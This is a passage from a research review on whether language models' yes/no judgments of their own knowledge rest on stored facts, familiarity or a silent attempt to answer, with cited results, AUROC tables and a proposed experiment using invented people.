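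A model asked for only "yes" or "no" can still attempt the question without writing the attempt down, because it can work out much of an answer in the single pass through its layers that produces the word. Sok and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty over the first token of an answer separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as its average uncertainty over the whole answer, while the second and third tokens did much worse. Most of the information a good judgment needs is therefore available when the model chooses its first token, before it has written anything. Yax and colleagues report that models trained to predict their own accuracy came to track the consistency of their answers early in training and accuracy only later. A judgment based on the start of an attempt would show much the same pattern.

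The two accounts predict different results for facts that a model has stored but can't recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often recognise such answers among several options without being able to produce them, and compared this to the feeling of knowing in people. If the judgment comes from checking what is stored, J should be higher for these facts than for facts the model never stored. If it comes from attempting an answer, J should be about equal for both, because the attempt fails either way. The names in the two groups have to be equally familiar, and the model about equally unsure how to begin its answer, or a difference in J could come from those factors instead.

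This is close to Hart's original procedure, but it is hard to find enough facts that the model never stored. The strongest models had stored nearly all of Calderon and colleagues' facts, leaving only about 40 to 110. It would be easier to use a weaker model, or to ask about invented people whose birthplaces no text states.

### Other models as judges

Another way to test a model's judgment is to compare it with another model's. If another model's "yes" predicts GPT-4o's accuracy as well as GPT-4o's own "yes" does, GPT-4o's judgment may rest on something anyone can see in the question.

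Moran and Whiting's main purpose was to decide between the accounts. They tested 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions from six test sets, including general-knowledge questions made by removing the passages from the SQuAD reading test. Each model said "yes" or "no" once per question. On the factual sets, the replies fitted a simple account in which all the models judged difficulty on roughly the same scale and differed mainly in where they put the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

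The researchers then compared pairs of models on questions that one model said it could answer and the other said it couldn't, to see whether the confident one did better. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the difference in confidence didn't predict which model did better, the average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on one of the mathematics sets. The small effect on general knowledge disappeared when they compared only models of similar overall accuracy. The main exception was another mathematics set, and the reasoning models' written solutions accounted for it.

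For one or two models per test set, they also collected 20 replies to each judgment question and measured how well the share of "yes" replies predicted a correct answer. The table gives AUROCs for this share and for two alternatives, the average of all the models' single replies and a simple classifier that used only surface features of the question's text.

| Questions | Model | Its own judgment | All models' average | Question text only |
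|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 |
| Mixed academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 |

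In six of the seven rows, the average of all the models predicted a model's accuracy better than that model's own judgment did, and in the seventh they tied. The gap is large for Claude 3 Haiku and small for GPT-4o on general knowledge. The average includes the model's own single reply, which improves the average's predictions a little. A tally of yes/no replies also probably loses some of the information J would contain.

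The more serious problem is that the result fits more than one of the three accounts. Cue familiarity would produce a shared scale of difficulty, because names that are famous in one model's training text are famous in the others'. Li and Shi's finding that a model's ranking of names followed how widely other models knew them also supports cue familiarity. But models trained on similar text know similar facts too, so even if all 20 had perfect access to their own memories, their judgments would agree on most questions, and the average would predict each model's accuracy fairly well. The pairwise scores are better evidence against direct access, because perfect access should show up where two models differ.

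Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a similar doubt in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They argue that a test of self-knowledge must be one that a judge who sees only the input would fail. In an earlier study, models had learned to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their stored answer (Paris, for the capital of France) held up inside the network against a false one in the prompt (Rome). Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the two names, each as the fixed list of numbers a model starts from when it processes a word. The classifier did at least as well as the models, scoring 0.49 against 0.46 for Llama 3 70B and 0.55 against 0.48 for Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that it was picking up how common the names are, which would again be a problem of familiarity.

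Their second, stricter requirement is that the report come from something in the model that represents its own state, not merely from a state that accompanies it. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold could be right every time without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. None of the experiments here tests for such a representation, and the direct-access account can be true without it, since it is only the claim that the judgment depends on whether the answer is stored.

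In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues say a model introspects only if its process for learning about its own states is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation. By that standard, J has to be more reliable than both another model's J and a classifier given the name's frequency. The "question text only" column above shows a weak version of that classifier, because surface features such as a question's length are poor indicators of fame.

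Some evidence goes against the doubters, but it comes from tasks other than knowledge judgments. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. This held for every family of models, including one that doesn't produce hidden reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in two small models that learned to predict their own behaviour. Each predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results mixed.

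Researchers also dispute what a model's advantage in judging itself would show. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), critics of one positive result argued that models simply predict similar models better, and that no model is more similar to a given model than itself. So if a Llama model judges its own knowledge better than a Qwen model judges it, the reason may be this similarity, and adding more outside models can't remove the problem.

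### Facts that only one model has learned

Invented facts make the comparison much stronger, because the experimenter controls which facts each model learns. The outside judge can then be a copy of the same model.

The experiment uses two copies of a model and two sets of 200 invented people, X and Y. Each copy is trained on 32 texts about each person. For each person in set X, eight of copy 1's texts state the birthplace, while eight of copy 2's mention that the person has a birthplace without naming it. For set Y, the copies' roles are reversed. Each name, alone or together with the word "birthplace", is then equally familiar to both copies, which differ only in whether their texts name the city. These J values are again invented.

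| | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1, which learned the birthplaces in X | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Copy 2, which learned the birthplaces in Y | 0.50 | 0.59 |

J is higher for the copy that learned the birthplaces, by 0.12 on set X and 0.18 on set Y, so knowing the fact raises J by 0.15 on average. The names in X seem slightly more familiar, since J averages 0.56 on X and 0.50 on Y, and copy 2 is slightly more likely to answer "yes". Both differences cancel out in the average.

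With real questions, the other models' average is informative because they were trained on much of the same text as the judged model, but here it is almost useless. The average of the two copies is 0.56 for X and 0.50 for Y, which does not show which copy learned which birthplaces, and a model that never saw the texts would be even less informative. The argument about similarity also carries little weight, because the copies are alike in nearly everything except the facts in question.

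The experimenter can also score each copy's J against copy 1's right and wrong answers over all 400 people. If J depends on having the answer, copy 1's judgments should predict its own accuracy well, and copy 2's should do worse than chance, since copy 2 learned the other half. If J depends only on how familiar the names and questions are, both copies' AUROCs should be close to 0.5. That difference would be easy to detect even with a few hundred people, whereas on real questions Moran and Whiting had to look for differences of a few hundredths.

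If copy 1 scored well when judging itself, that would rule out judgments based on the question alone. It would not rule out a silent attempt to answer, because copy 1 is also the only copy that can come up with the right city. Ruling out a silent attempt still requires the stored but unrecallable facts described above.

The same pair of copies can test familiarity. Copy 1 reads the names in X 128 times and those in Y 8 times, copy 2 does the reverse, and neither ever reads a birthplace. If each copy's J is higher for the names it has read more often, while its answers about them stay wrong and are no more consistent, then the judgment depends on how often that copy has read the name.
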